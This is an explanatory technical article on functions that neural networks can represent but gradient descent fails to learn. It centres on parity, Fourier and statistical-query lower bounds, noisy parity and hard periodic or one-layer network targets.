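# Functions that neural networks can represent but gradient descent fails to learn

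## What does it mean for a function to be representable but not learnable?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by starting from random values and running gradient descent, which changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. A function is representable if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if gradient descent arrives at such a setting. The first condition is usually easy to meet, because a network with a wide enough hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes (a result known as universal approximation). But gradient descent fails to learn some functions that are very simple to write down. The standard example is parity, the function that computes whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits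 is odd or even.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with one more adjustable number (the bias, which also counts as a weight) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others alone. Units between the input and the output form hidden layers. With one hidden layer of $m$ units, the whole network is

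$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs and all the $u_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are weights.

Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, averaged over examples. Averaged over every input that the data source could produce, it becomes the population loss, which is what engineers care about in the end and can normally only estimate. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slopes and repeats:

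$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that popularised the method for networks with hidden layers, described it as steepest descent on a surface whose height at each point is the error. They also explained the random start. If all weights begin equal, the hidden units receive identical corrections and stay identical forever.

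Computing the gradient over all the data before every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a noisy estimate from a small random set of examples, called a batch. The batches can come from a fixed training set, which SGD goes through many times (each pass is an epoch), or from a source that produces new examples at every step. For parity, the failure looks different in these two cases.

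A function is *representable* by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, exactly or nearly. It is *learnable by gradient descent* if training from a standard random start reaches low error on new inputs in a feasible number of steps and examples. The definition specifies a standard random start because, as Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, one could otherwise begin with weights that already compute the target, leaving nothing to learn. The question of learnability therefore only makes sense if the starting weights carry no information about the target.

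### Parity, and a small network that computes it

Take $n$ bits $b_1,\dots,b_n$, each 0 or 1, and a set $S$ of positions. The parity on $S$ is the sum of the bits in $S$, modulo 2:

$$\text{parity}_S(b)=\sum_{i\in S} b_i \bmod 2 .$$

It equals 1 when an odd number of the chosen bits are ones. Bits outside $S$ have no effect. Theorists usually prefer a second notation, in which each bit 0 becomes $x_i=+1$ and each bit 1 becomes $x_i=-1$. The parity is then a plain product,

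$$p_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

which is $+1$ for an even number of minus ones and $-1$ for an odd number. (Some authors match the values the other way round, with $+1$ for a one. At worst this flips the sign of the whole function.) In either notation, flipping any single bit in $S$ flips the answer, and for any non-empty $S$ exactly half of all inputs have each label, so guessing is right half the time.

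Parity looks like a job for a complicated circuit, but a network with three hidden units computes it for three bits. Let $s$ be the sum of the bits, which any unit can form by giving each bit the weight 1. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

is the parity:

| $s$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ | $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ | $+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
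| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The output is a zigzag when plotted against $s$. The first unit makes it rise with slope 1, the second turns it downward at $s=1$, and the third turns it up again at $s=2$. Each further bit in $S$ adds one unit, with coefficients alternating between $+2$ and $-2$, and bits outside $S$ get weight zero. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) builds the same zigzag for $k$ bits with $k+1$ units, but the last unit only flattens the line beyond $s=k$, and $s$ never exceeds $k$. That unit is therefore unnecessary, and *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) uses $N$ units for $N$ bits.

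The figure that recurs in the theory is $|S|+1$ hidden units, where $|S|$ is the number of bits in $S$. It comes from Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, who call the result folklore. The extra unit is bookkeeping: their outputs are $\pm1$, which takes the zigzag plus a constant, and their network (the one in the first formula above) has no output bias to supply a constant. With $k$ minus ones among the bits in $S$, their construction gives

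$$(2k+1)+\sum_{j=1}^{|S|}4j(-1)^j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2k+1-2j),$$

and for three minus ones this is $7-20+24-12=-1$, as it should be. The weights are also modest. Taken together as one long vector, they have length at most $6|S|^{3/2}$, so the solution doesn't sit at some absurdly distant point that no training run could reach in time.

All of this works because parity depends only on a count. Liang and Lin (2022), in *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model*, use a less efficient construction, in which three ReLU units make a narrow spike at each possible count, for at most $3(k+1)$ units in total. With suitable spike heights, this construction can represent any function of the count, not just parity.

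Parity has long been a test case for neural networks. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed machines that take a weighted vote over fixed feature detectors. They proved that such a machine can compute the parity of $n$ bits only if at least one detector is connected to all $n$ of them, a theorem that the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* treat as the most important in the book. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, Minsky and Papert also knew that a layer of hidden units removes this obstacle, but thought the real problem was that networks with hidden units had no learning rule like the simple, guaranteed one for networks without them. The 1985 report, published as a book chapter in 1986, presented backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient through hidden layers, and tested it on parities of two to eight bits. In the four-bit case, training reached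 a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible inputs. The hidden units counted the ones in the input, and their outgoing weights alternated in sign, which is nearly the zigzag above. In the two-bit case (exclusive-or, or XOR), training got stuck only twice in hundreds of runs. These results were encouraging, but training used every possible input, which left no new ones to test the network on and would be impractical for long inputs, since 30 bits have more than a billion possible values.

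### Parity as a set of linear equations

Now suppose that $S$ is hidden and has to be worked out from examples. Write the secret as a list $v_1,\dots,v_n$, with $v_i=1$ if position $i$ belongs to $S$ and $v_i=0$ if not. An example with bits $b$ and label $y$ then states that

$$v_1b_1+v_2b_2+\dots+v_nb_n=y \pmod 2 .$$

The bits and the label are known, so this is a linear equation in the unknowns $v_i$. We can solve it with school algebra, except that addition is modulo 2, where $1+1=0$.

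Here is a case with three bits and three examples:

- Input 110 has label 1, so $v_1+v_2=1$.
- Input 011 has label 1, so $v_2+v_3=1$.
- Input 111 has label 0, so $v_1+v_2+v_3=0$.

Adding the first equation to the third cancels $v_1$ and $v_2$ and leaves $v_3=1$. The second equation then gives $v_2=0$, and the first gives $v_1=1$, so the hidden set contains the first and third positions. Gaussian elimination cancels unknowns systematically in this way. It takes on the order of $n^3$ single-bit operations, which is trivial for any $n$ in this literature.

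It also needs few examples. Any wrong set disagrees with the true one on exactly half of all inputs, so it matches the labels of $n+m$ random examples with probability $2^{-(n+m)}$. There are fewer than $2^n$ wrong sets, so the chance that any of them matches every label is below $2^{-m}$. For 30 bits, 40 examples determine the true set with probability above 99.9%. Abbe and Sandon give the general requirement as $n$ plus a term of order $\log n$.

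Once elimination has produced $S$, the zigzag formula turns it directly into weights. So a fast, reliable procedure other than gradient descent can take examples of a hidden parity and return a small network that computes it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), ranks the possible claims about a model and a function from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that some setting of the model equals the function. The next is that the function minimises the expected loss, followed by the claims that finite data suffice to identify it and that some tractable algorithm finds it from finite data. The strongest is that gradient descent, the algorithm nearly everyone uses, finds it. All of these claims hold for parity except the last, which makes it a clean example. With most hard functions, one can suspect that there were too few data or that the problem was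 hard for every algorithm.

Elimination fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and Abbe and Sandon note that parity with noisy labels can be hard for any algorithm. But the data in the experiments below are noiseless, so noise doesn't explain gradient descent's failure there. Elimination keeps whole examples and combines them exactly, whereas SGD uses each batch to adjust the weights slightly and then discards it. For a large hidden parity, that adjustment carries almost no information about $S$.

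### Three ways to fail

*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) warns that learning can fail in two ways even when a network can represent the function. The optimizer may not find the right weights, or training may choose the wrong function because of overfitting. A third kind of failure occurs when the network can't represent the function at all, and people often confuse the three.

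**No weights compute the function.** A single threshold unit outputs 1 when $w_1b_1+w_2b_2>\theta$ and 0 otherwise. For two-bit parity, input 00 requires $\theta\ge 0$, while 10 and 01 require $w_1>\theta$ and $w_2>\theta$. Then $w_1+w_2>2\theta\ge\theta$, so the unit outputs 1 on input 11, where the correct answer is 0. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a more modern example, a network whose output is a polynomial in the inputs of degree below $k$. Such a network cannot represent a parity of $k$ bits, or even a function with any correlation to one. Training cannot fix either case, so a different or larger network is needed.

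**Training cannot fit its examples.** Good weights exist, but the loss stays high even on the training data. *QuasiNet* (2024) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on small parities for up to 10,000 epochs, and found no hidden-layer size that worked above five bits. That limit is not general, since Rumelhart and colleagues had reached eight bits in 1985, and much depends on step sizes, starting weights and training time. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a ReLU network with $10d$ hidden units on random parities over $d$ bits, with inputs drawn uniformly. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as $d$ grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing in reasonable time, although it had 300 hidden units and 31 are enough to represent any parity on 30 bits.

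**Training fits its examples but fails on new inputs.** Abbe and Sandon generated images of a 13-by-13 grid, with each of the 169 squares black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 of these images for up to 80 epochs. It fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on 1,000 others. The training set was large enough to identify the rule, since by the count above, 1,000 examples are several times what elimination would need to find a hidden parity on 169 bits. But the network has roughly 55,000 weights, enough to store 1,000 labels in many ways that have nothing to do with parity, and training found one of those.

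A large parity produces one of the last two failures, depending on where the batches come from. If every batch is new, the network can't lower its loss by memorising, because inputs of 30 or more bits rarely repeat. The loss on each batch is then an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and it stays at the level of guessing. If the training set is fixed and the network is big enough to memorise it, the training loss falls but the error on new inputs stays at one half, so the training curve alone would make the run look successful. Both failures happen because training never finds $S$.

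Networks trained on small parities can memorise the training examples first and generalise later. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) trained networks on the parity of all ten bits, using 20%, 50% or 80% of the 1,024 possible inputs. The loss on the remaining inputs fell well after the training loss had, a delay known as grokking, and it tended to fall later when the training share was smaller. "Fails to learn" therefore always means failing within a given number of steps and examples, and the interesting question is how fast the numbers required grow with the number of bits.

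### Local and global search

Gradient descent is a local search. It improves a single candidate, the current weights, in small steps, using only information from the immediate neighbourhood of those weights. A global search would return the best-scoring candidate in the whole space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see the mismatch between a global objective and the local properties of the loss used to pursue it as one of deep learning's main deficiencies.

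*Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) demonstrates the difference between representing a function and learning it. The experiment starts with known weights for a deep network that computes parity efficiently, adds random noise to them, and trains from there, with 1,000 newly drawn inputs in each batch. The error fell to zero when the noise was small but stayed large when there was a lot of it. A second version made the problem much easier by training only the weights that are nonzero in the known solution, so the network had to learn the values of the connections but not which ones to use. Training still failed when the starting noise was large enough. Gradient descent can reach the solution from weights close enough to it, but randomly chosen starting weights almost never are.

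A global search on the population loss would return a network that computes parity, because such a network has the lowest possible loss. In some arguments about risk from advanced AI, training is pictured as this kind of search. With the 1,000 dot images, however, the score was the training loss, and SGD did about as well as any search could, because it fitted the examples. Weights that compute parity and weights that merely store 1,000 labels can both fit the training images perfectly, so a global search on the training loss alone could return either.

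## Why does the gradient reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity?

Gradient descent works when a slightly better network has a slightly lower loss, because the slopes then lead towards the answer. With a hidden parity, a guess at the set $S$ that is right about every position but one predicts the labels no better than chance, so its loss is no lower than that of any other wrong guess. As a result, the slopes at a typical setting of the weights are almost the same whatever $S$ is.

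### Distinct parities are uncorrelated

Let $S$ be the hidden set and $T$ a guess. The product $p_S(x)\,p_T(x)$ is $+1$ on inputs where the two parities agree and $-1$ where they differ. Any bit in both sets appears twice in this product and drops out, since $x_i^2=1$, which leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets. Now suppose the inputs are uniform, meaning that each bit is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Every bit then averages to zero, and the average of a product of independent bits is the product of their averages. So

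$$\mathbb{E}_x[p_S(x)\,p_T(x)]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S=T,\\ 0 & \text{if } S\neq T.\end{cases}$$

Two functions are uncorrelated, or orthogonal, if their product averages to zero. If $S$ is the first fifteen positions and $T$ is the first fourteen, the two parities agree exactly when $x_{15}=+1$, which is half the time. A guess that shares no positions with $S$ also agrees half the time.

A network's output is usually some other function of the bits, partway between many parities. But there are $2^n$ parities on $n$ bits, as many as there are inputs, and because they are orthogonal they work like perpendicular axes. Any function $f$ of the bits is a weighted sum of them:

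$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\,p_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,p_S(x)].$$

The weight $\hat f(S)$ is a Fourier coefficient, and it is simply the correlation between $f$ and one particular parity. Pythagoras's theorem holds for these axes too, under the name of Parseval's identity:

$$\sum_S \hat f(S)^2=\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)^2].$$

If the values of $f$ stay between $-1$ and $1$, the squared coefficients add up to at most 1. Such a function can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most a hundred parities, and of 0.01 or more with at most ten thousand. With 30 bits there are more than a billion parities, so the average squared coefficient is less than one billionth.

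### How much the gradient varies with the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this fact to prove a theorem about gradients. Fix the weights $w$ at any values, and let $L_S(w)$ be the population loss when the hidden set is $S$. Then draw the target at random from a family $\mathcal H$ of candidates and ask how far the gradient moves from one target to another. If the candidates are mutually orthogonal and have a mean square of at most 1, then

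$$\mathrm{Var}_S\big[\nabla L_S(w)\big]\le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal H|}.$$

The variance here is the mean squared distance between the gradient for a random target and the average gradient over all targets. For parities on $n$ bits, $|\mathcal H|=2^n$.

$G$ measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. Its square, $G^2$, is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, averaged over inputs. $G$ doesn't depend on the target. For a network with 300 hidden units, 30 input bits and a common random initialization, a rough calculation puts $G^2$ in the hundreds.

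The proof is short. Take the squared loss $\tfrac12\big(N(x)-p_S(x)\big)^2$, and write $g_j(x)$ for the derivative of the output $N(x)$ with respect to the $j$-th weight. By the chain rule, the slope of the population loss along that weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(N-p_S)\,g_j\big]=\mathbb{E}[N g_j]-\mathbb{E}[p_S\,g_j].$$

The first term on the right is the same for every target. The second is $\hat g_j(S)$, the Fourier coefficient of $g_j$ at the hidden set, so the slope depends on $S$ only through one coefficient out of $2^n$. Parseval's identity limits how large these coefficients can be on average:

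$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \hat g_j(S)^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]}{2^n}.$$

Summing this over all the weights gives $G^2/2^n$ as the mean squared distance between the gradient and the fixed vector with entries $\mathbb{E}[Ng_j]$. The variance can't be larger, because the mean squared distance is smallest when measured from the average gradient.

The argument holds for any number of layers, any width and any wiring. A bigger network usually has a larger $G$, but $G$ would have to grow exponentially with $n$ to offset the denominator. The theorem also covers the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-N(x)\,y)$ for a label $y=\pm1$, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Because the label takes only two values, the slope again splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part proportional to it, and the rest of the proof is the same.

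### The signal at 30 bits

For $n=30$, the denominator is about $1.07\times10^9$, whose square root is 32,768. So the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most $G/32{,}768$.

SGD adds sampling noise to this signal. Under the hinge loss, as long as the network's outputs stay between $-1$ and $1$, a single example contributes exactly $-p_S(x)\,g(x)$ to the gradient, where $g(x)$ is the vector of the derivatives $g_j(x)$. The typical length of this contribution is $G$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples reduces the random error to about $G/\sqrt B$, which is roughly $G/32$ for a batch of 1,000. The noise is then about a thousand times as large as the signal. Rescaling the network doesn't help, because both are proportional to $G$.

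A batch would need about $2^{30}$ examples, as many as there are possible inputs, to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Taking many small steps also averages out noise, but reducing it to the size of the signal would take about a million batches of 1,000, which is also a billion examples. Each additional input bit doubles the number of examples needed.

This agrees with the experiment described earlier, in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training stall at around 30 bits. They used the hinge loss, so the theorem covers their case directly. According to the theorem, the signal shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 with each added bit. The number of bits at which training fails therefore depends on the batch size and how long the experimenter is willing to train, and 30 is not a sharp threshold.

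They also estimated the signal-to-noise ratio directly, using a task with images. Each input was a set of $k$ images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the $k$ slopes. One network scored the images and a second combined the scores, and both were trained only on the final label. Training succeeded for one and two images and failed completely for three. At the starting weights, the estimated ratio was so small for three or more images that sampling noise and rounding errors could hide the signal. Parity of three bits is trivial for a network that receives the bits directly, but this one had to learn to read each bit from an image, and the parity label provided almost no useful feedback for learning that.

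### A flat landscape

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that are noisy and carry too little information. They disagree with Gülçehre and Bengio, who explained the failure of a similar experiment with images in a common way, by saying that gradient descent gets trapped in a bad local minimum. At such a point, every small move raises the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere.

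With the hinge loss, one can write the landscape down. While the outputs stay between $-1$ and $1$,

$$L_S(w)=1-\mathbb{E}[N(x)\,p_S(x)]=1-\hat N(S).$$

The loss is 1 minus a single Fourier coefficient of the network, and for almost every hidden set that coefficient is tiny. The loss surface is therefore nearly flat at height 1, except for a hole around the weights that compute $p_S$. With the squared loss, the surface outside the hole slopes, but the slope is the same for every target and leads towards a network that outputs zero everywhere. Abbe and Sandon similarly describe training as comparing the current network with slightly changed versions of itself and moving towards higher correlation with the target. It makes little progress when none of these versions correlates noticeably with the target.

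A toy model shows that bad local minima aren't needed for the failure. Give each bit a dial $q_i$ between 0 (leave the bit out) and 1 (include it), and let the output be

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\,(1-q_i+q_i x_i).$$

With every dial at 0 or 1, this is exactly a parity. The output never leaves the range from $-1$ to $1$, so the hinge loss is

$$1-\prod_{i\in S}q_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-q_i).$$

As long as no dial is exactly at 0 or 1, turning up any dial in $S$ or turning down any other dial lowers the loss, so the gradient has the correct sign for every bit. But if all the dials start at one half, each slope has size $2^{1-n}$, which is about two billionths for 30 bits.

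Training on finite batches makes this worse. At that starting point, an example affects the gradient only if exactly one of its 30 bits is $-1$. The label of such an example shows whether that bit belongs to $S$, but there are only 30 such inputs among about a billion. With batches of 1,000, only about one batch in 36,000 contains such an example, and the gradient computed on every other batch is exactly zero.

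### Learning from averages

The variance theorem applies to one fixed setting of the weights, but a training run passes through many, each of which depends on earlier gradients. To rule out learning over a whole run, it helps to model what information the algorithm can get at each step. Kearns (1998) introduced such a model in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, originally to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels.

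In the statistical query model, the learner queries an oracle instead of receiving examples. Each query consists of a function $q(x,y)$ of an input and its label, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and a tolerance $\tau$. The oracle returns some number within $\tau$ of the average of $q$ over the data distribution. For instance, a learner might ask how often the third bit equals the label, to within one percentage point. Each query may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

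We can simulate the oracle by averaging $q$ over enough examples. This takes roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples, times a factor that depends on the desired confidence. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 at 99% confidence takes about ten million examples. The tolerance therefore represents a limit on the amount of data.

A gradient fits this description because each of its entries is an average over the data of a quantity computed from a single example (rescaled, if necessary, to lie between $-1$ and $1$). In *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, Boix-Adserà counts one query for each weight at each step. A network with 1,000 hidden units on 100 bits has about 100,000 weights, so 100,000 training steps amount to about $10^{10}$ queries. Ordinary SGD doesn't fit exactly, because it computes its updates from individual examples. Reyzin (2020) notes in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*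 that, strictly speaking, one can run only a noisy variant of SGD through the oracle.

### The lower bound by counting

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a counting argument that needs only Parseval's identity. Begin with queries of the form $y\,q_0(x)$, which ask for the correlation between the label and some function $q_0$ of the learner's choosing. If the hidden set is $S$, the true answer is

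$$\mathbb{E}[p_S(x)\,q_0(x)]=\hat q_0(S).$$

The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ sets have a coefficient of size $\tau$ or more. For every other set, zero is within the tolerance, and the oracle may return zero. One such answer rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. After $m$ of them, at least $2^n-m/\tau^2$ candidates remain, so to find the hidden set the learner needs about

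$$2^n\,\tau^2$$

queries.

Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help. While all the answers are zero, the learner makes the same sequence of queries for every target that is still possible. This doesn't require an adversarial oracle either. If $S$ is random, the chance that any of $m$ queries has a true answer of size $\tau$ or more is at most $m/(2^n\tau^2)$.

Other kinds of query add nothing. Since the label is $+1$ or $-1$, any query splits in two:

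$$q(x,y)=\frac{q(x,1)+q(x,-1)}{2}+y\,\frac{q(x,1)-q(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The first part does not depend on the label, so its average is the same for every hidden set. The second part has the form that the count already covers. Reyzin credits this decomposition to Bshouty and Feldman.

Parseval's identity also limits a learner that settles for a rough approximation instead of finding $S$. To be right 51% of the time, the function it outputs needs a correlation of at least 0.02 with the target, and no function with values $\pm1$ has that high a correlation with more than 2,500 parities.

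With $n=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, there are about $1.27\times10^{30}$ candidates and each query rules out at most a million of them, so learning takes about $10^{24}$ queries. The training run above made $10^{10}$ queries, so learning would take $10^{14}$ such runs. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-15}$ makes the bound on the number of queries trivial, but estimating a single answer that precisely from data takes on the order of $10^{30}$ examples.

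Kearns proved the original result by bounding a variance. For any query with values 0 and 1, the variance of the true answer across random parities is at most $1/2^{n+2}$, which is essentially the gradient theorem for a single query. His proof relies on no unproven assumption about what computers can do efficiently, because the answers don't contain enough information to identify the parity, however long the learner analyses them.

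The same reasoning extends beyond parity through the statistical query (SQ) dimension, the largest number $D$ such that a class contains $D$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/D$ in size. For parities $D=2^n$, since all $2^n of them are orthogonal. In Reyzin's statement of a theorem that Blum, Furst, Jackson and colleagues proved in 1994, a learner whose tolerances are never below $\tau$ needs at least $(D\tau^2-1)/2$ queries to reach a correlation of $\tau$ with the target. For parities on 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about $6\times10^{23}$ queries, half the rough count above. Conversely, if the SQ dimension is small, a learner can query the correlation between the target and each of the $D$ functions, and at least one of them will predict the target better than chance.

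### Why elimination escapes, and what noise does to it

Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity on 100 bits from little more than 100 examples, so the examples must contain information that the averages lack. Each labelled example gives an exact equation, which rules out half of the remaining candidates unless earlier examples already imply it. A statistical query with tolerance 0.001 rules out at most a million of the $10^{30}$ candidates. Elimination depends on which label came with which input, and averaging over many examples loses that record. A learner can't recover an individual equation by asking about one specific input either, because that input appears with probability $2^{-100}$ and so contributes far less than the tolerance to any average.

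Few algorithms have this advantage. Reyzin lists gradient descent, support vector machines, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and simulated annealing among the methods that have versions based on statistical queries. The exceptions he gives are variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing.

But elimination relies on every equation being exactly true. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. The sum of $t$ equations is then correct only if an even number of the $t$ labels are wrong, and its correlation with the truth is

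$$(1-2\eta)^t.$$

When 10% of labels are wrong, a sum of two equations is right 82% of the time and a sum of ten about 55%. Elimination on $n$ unknowns typically adds about half of its equations together. For 100 bits, that means adding around 50, and the correlation between the summed label and its correct value falls to about 0.000014. For 1,000 bits, the correlation is around $10^{-49}$, which is too small for the answer to be of any use.

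One remedy is to add fewer equations. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, collect so many examples that some short sums cancel every unknown except one. Each of these sums provides weak evidence about the remaining unknown, and a majority vote over many of them determines its value. The method searches for short sums because the correlation drops exponentially with the number of equations in a sum, as *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains. The procedure needs $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$ examples and a similar amount of time, which is faster than trying all $2^n$ sets but still far from practical for large $n$.

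The algorithm also settled a theoretical question by showing that some classes can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. Blum and colleagues considered parities that involve only the first $k$ bits, with $k$ about $\log n\,\log\log n$. There are $2^k=n^{\log\log n}$ of these parities, a number that grows faster than any power of $n$, so no efficient statistical query learner exists. But $k/\log k$ is about $\log n$, so their algorithm runs in polynomial time.

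According to Reyzin, it is widely believed that no efficient algorithm can learn parities over all $n$ bits from noisy labels. Cryptographers have proposed public-key encryption schemes based on variants of this problem.

Averages are much less fragile, because random label errors at rate $\eta$ multiply the correlation between the label and any function of the input by $1-2\eta$, and a learner who knows $\eta$ can divide by that factor. Kearns used this idea to prove that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels. So gradient descent's reliance on averages keeps it from finding a large parity, but also lets it tolerate a fair number of wrong labels on other tasks.

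Noise in the gradient makes a hidden parity much harder to learn than noise in the labels does. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent fails on random parities when the noise added to its gradients is exponentially small. They point out that the same amount of noise in the labels would be effectively no noise, and that Gaussian elimination would still work.

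## Which functions besides parity give gradient descent too little signal?

The argument that gradient descent fails to learn parity relies only on there being a huge family of candidate targets, no two of which are correlated. Theorists have found similar families among functions of real-valued inputs, including functions computed by small, ordinary-looking networks. Gradient descent can also fail on a single known function if that function oscillates fast enough. In milder cases the signal at the start of training is weak but usable, and the number of examples needed grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs.

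### Periodic functions of a hidden direction

A parity is a kind of wave because it can be written as $p_S=\cos(\pi s)$, where $s$ is the number of ones among the bits in $S$. This count is a weighted sum of the input bits, with hidden weights of 0 and 1. In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) studied the same structure with real-valued inputs. The target is $\psi(w^*\cdot x)$, where $w^*$ is a hidden vector and $\psi$ has period 1 and stays between $-1$ and $1$. This function oscillates along the direction of $w^*$, more rapidly when $w^*$ is longer, and is constant in every perpendicular direction.

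If $\psi$ is a triangle wave, one hidden layer of ReLU units can produce its zigzag, much as it does for parity. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) uses $4R+2$ units to match a periodic function wherever $w^*\cdot x$ lies between $-R$ and $R$. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian (each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and $w^*$ has length 10. Then $R=60$ covers all but about two inputs in a billion, so 242 hidden units are enough.

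Shamir fixes the weights $w$ of any network and draws the direction of $w^*$ at random, with length $2r$. For Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{w^*}\big[\nabla L(w)\big]\le G(w)^2\,e^{-\Omega(\min(d,\,r^2))},$$

where $G$ is the same sensitivity as before and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. So once the length of $w^*$ is around $\sqrt d$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is exponentially small in $d$. The result also holds for mixtures of Gaussians and many other smooth distributions.

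One case is simple enough to write out in full. Let the target be $\cos(2\pi w^*\cdot x)$ and the model $\cos(2\pi w\cdot x)$, so that the learner knows everything except $w^*$. With standard Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error is

$$1+\tfrac12e^{-8\pi^2|w|^2}+\tfrac12e^{-8\pi^2|w^*|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2|w-w^*|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2|w+w^*|^2}.$$

For a $w^*$ of length 2 or more, this surface is a plateau at height 1 with a bump at the origin and two holes, centered at $w^*$ and $-w^*$. Both of these points are correct solutions, and there are no other minima. But at a distance of 1 from $w^*$, the surface is less than three billionths below the plateau. Shamir points out that dividing the gradient by its length, a common remedy for flat regions, would require unrealistically precise gradients here.

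These results concern gradient methods. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, single periodic neurons are hard to learn for every polynomial-time algorithm.

### Ordinary networks on Gaussian inputs

A target can be hard to learn without having many tight ripples, as Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) showed in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*. Their inputs are standard Gaussian in $n$ dimensions, and the labels are the exact outputs of a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU or sigmoid units. They prove that gradient descent on the squared loss needs $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ queries to learn this class, even with a tolerance as small as $n^{-\Omega(\log m)}$. If $m$ grows as a power of $n$, the number of queries grows faster than every power of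 $n$.

The construction imitates parity. Choose a set $S$ of $k$ inputs and create one hidden unit for each of the $2^k$ ways of assigning signs to them. Let $\epsilon$ be one such pattern, with sign $\epsilon_i=\pm1$ for input $i$. Its unit enters the output with a coefficient equal to the product of the signs:

$$f_S(x)=\sum_{\epsilon}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}\epsilon_i\Big)\;\phi\Big(k^{-1/2}\sum_{i\in S}\epsilon_i x_i\Big).$$

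The outer sum runs over all $2^k$ patterns, and $\phi$ is the hidden units' nonlinear function. With two inputs and ReLU units, the four terms reduce to

$$\frac{|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\;\mathrm{sign}(x_1x_2)\,\min(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

The sign of the output is the parity of the two inputs' signs, and its size depends on the smaller input.

For every $k$, reversing the sign of an input in $S$ reverses the sign of $f_S$, and reversing the sign of any other input does not change $f_S$. Networks with different sets $S$ and $T$ are therefore uncorrelated. Some input $x_i$ belongs to exactly one of the two sets, so replacing $x_i$ by $-x_i$ reverses the sign of $f_S(x)f_T(x)$. This replacement does not change the Gaussian distribution, so the average of the product equals its own negative and must be zero.

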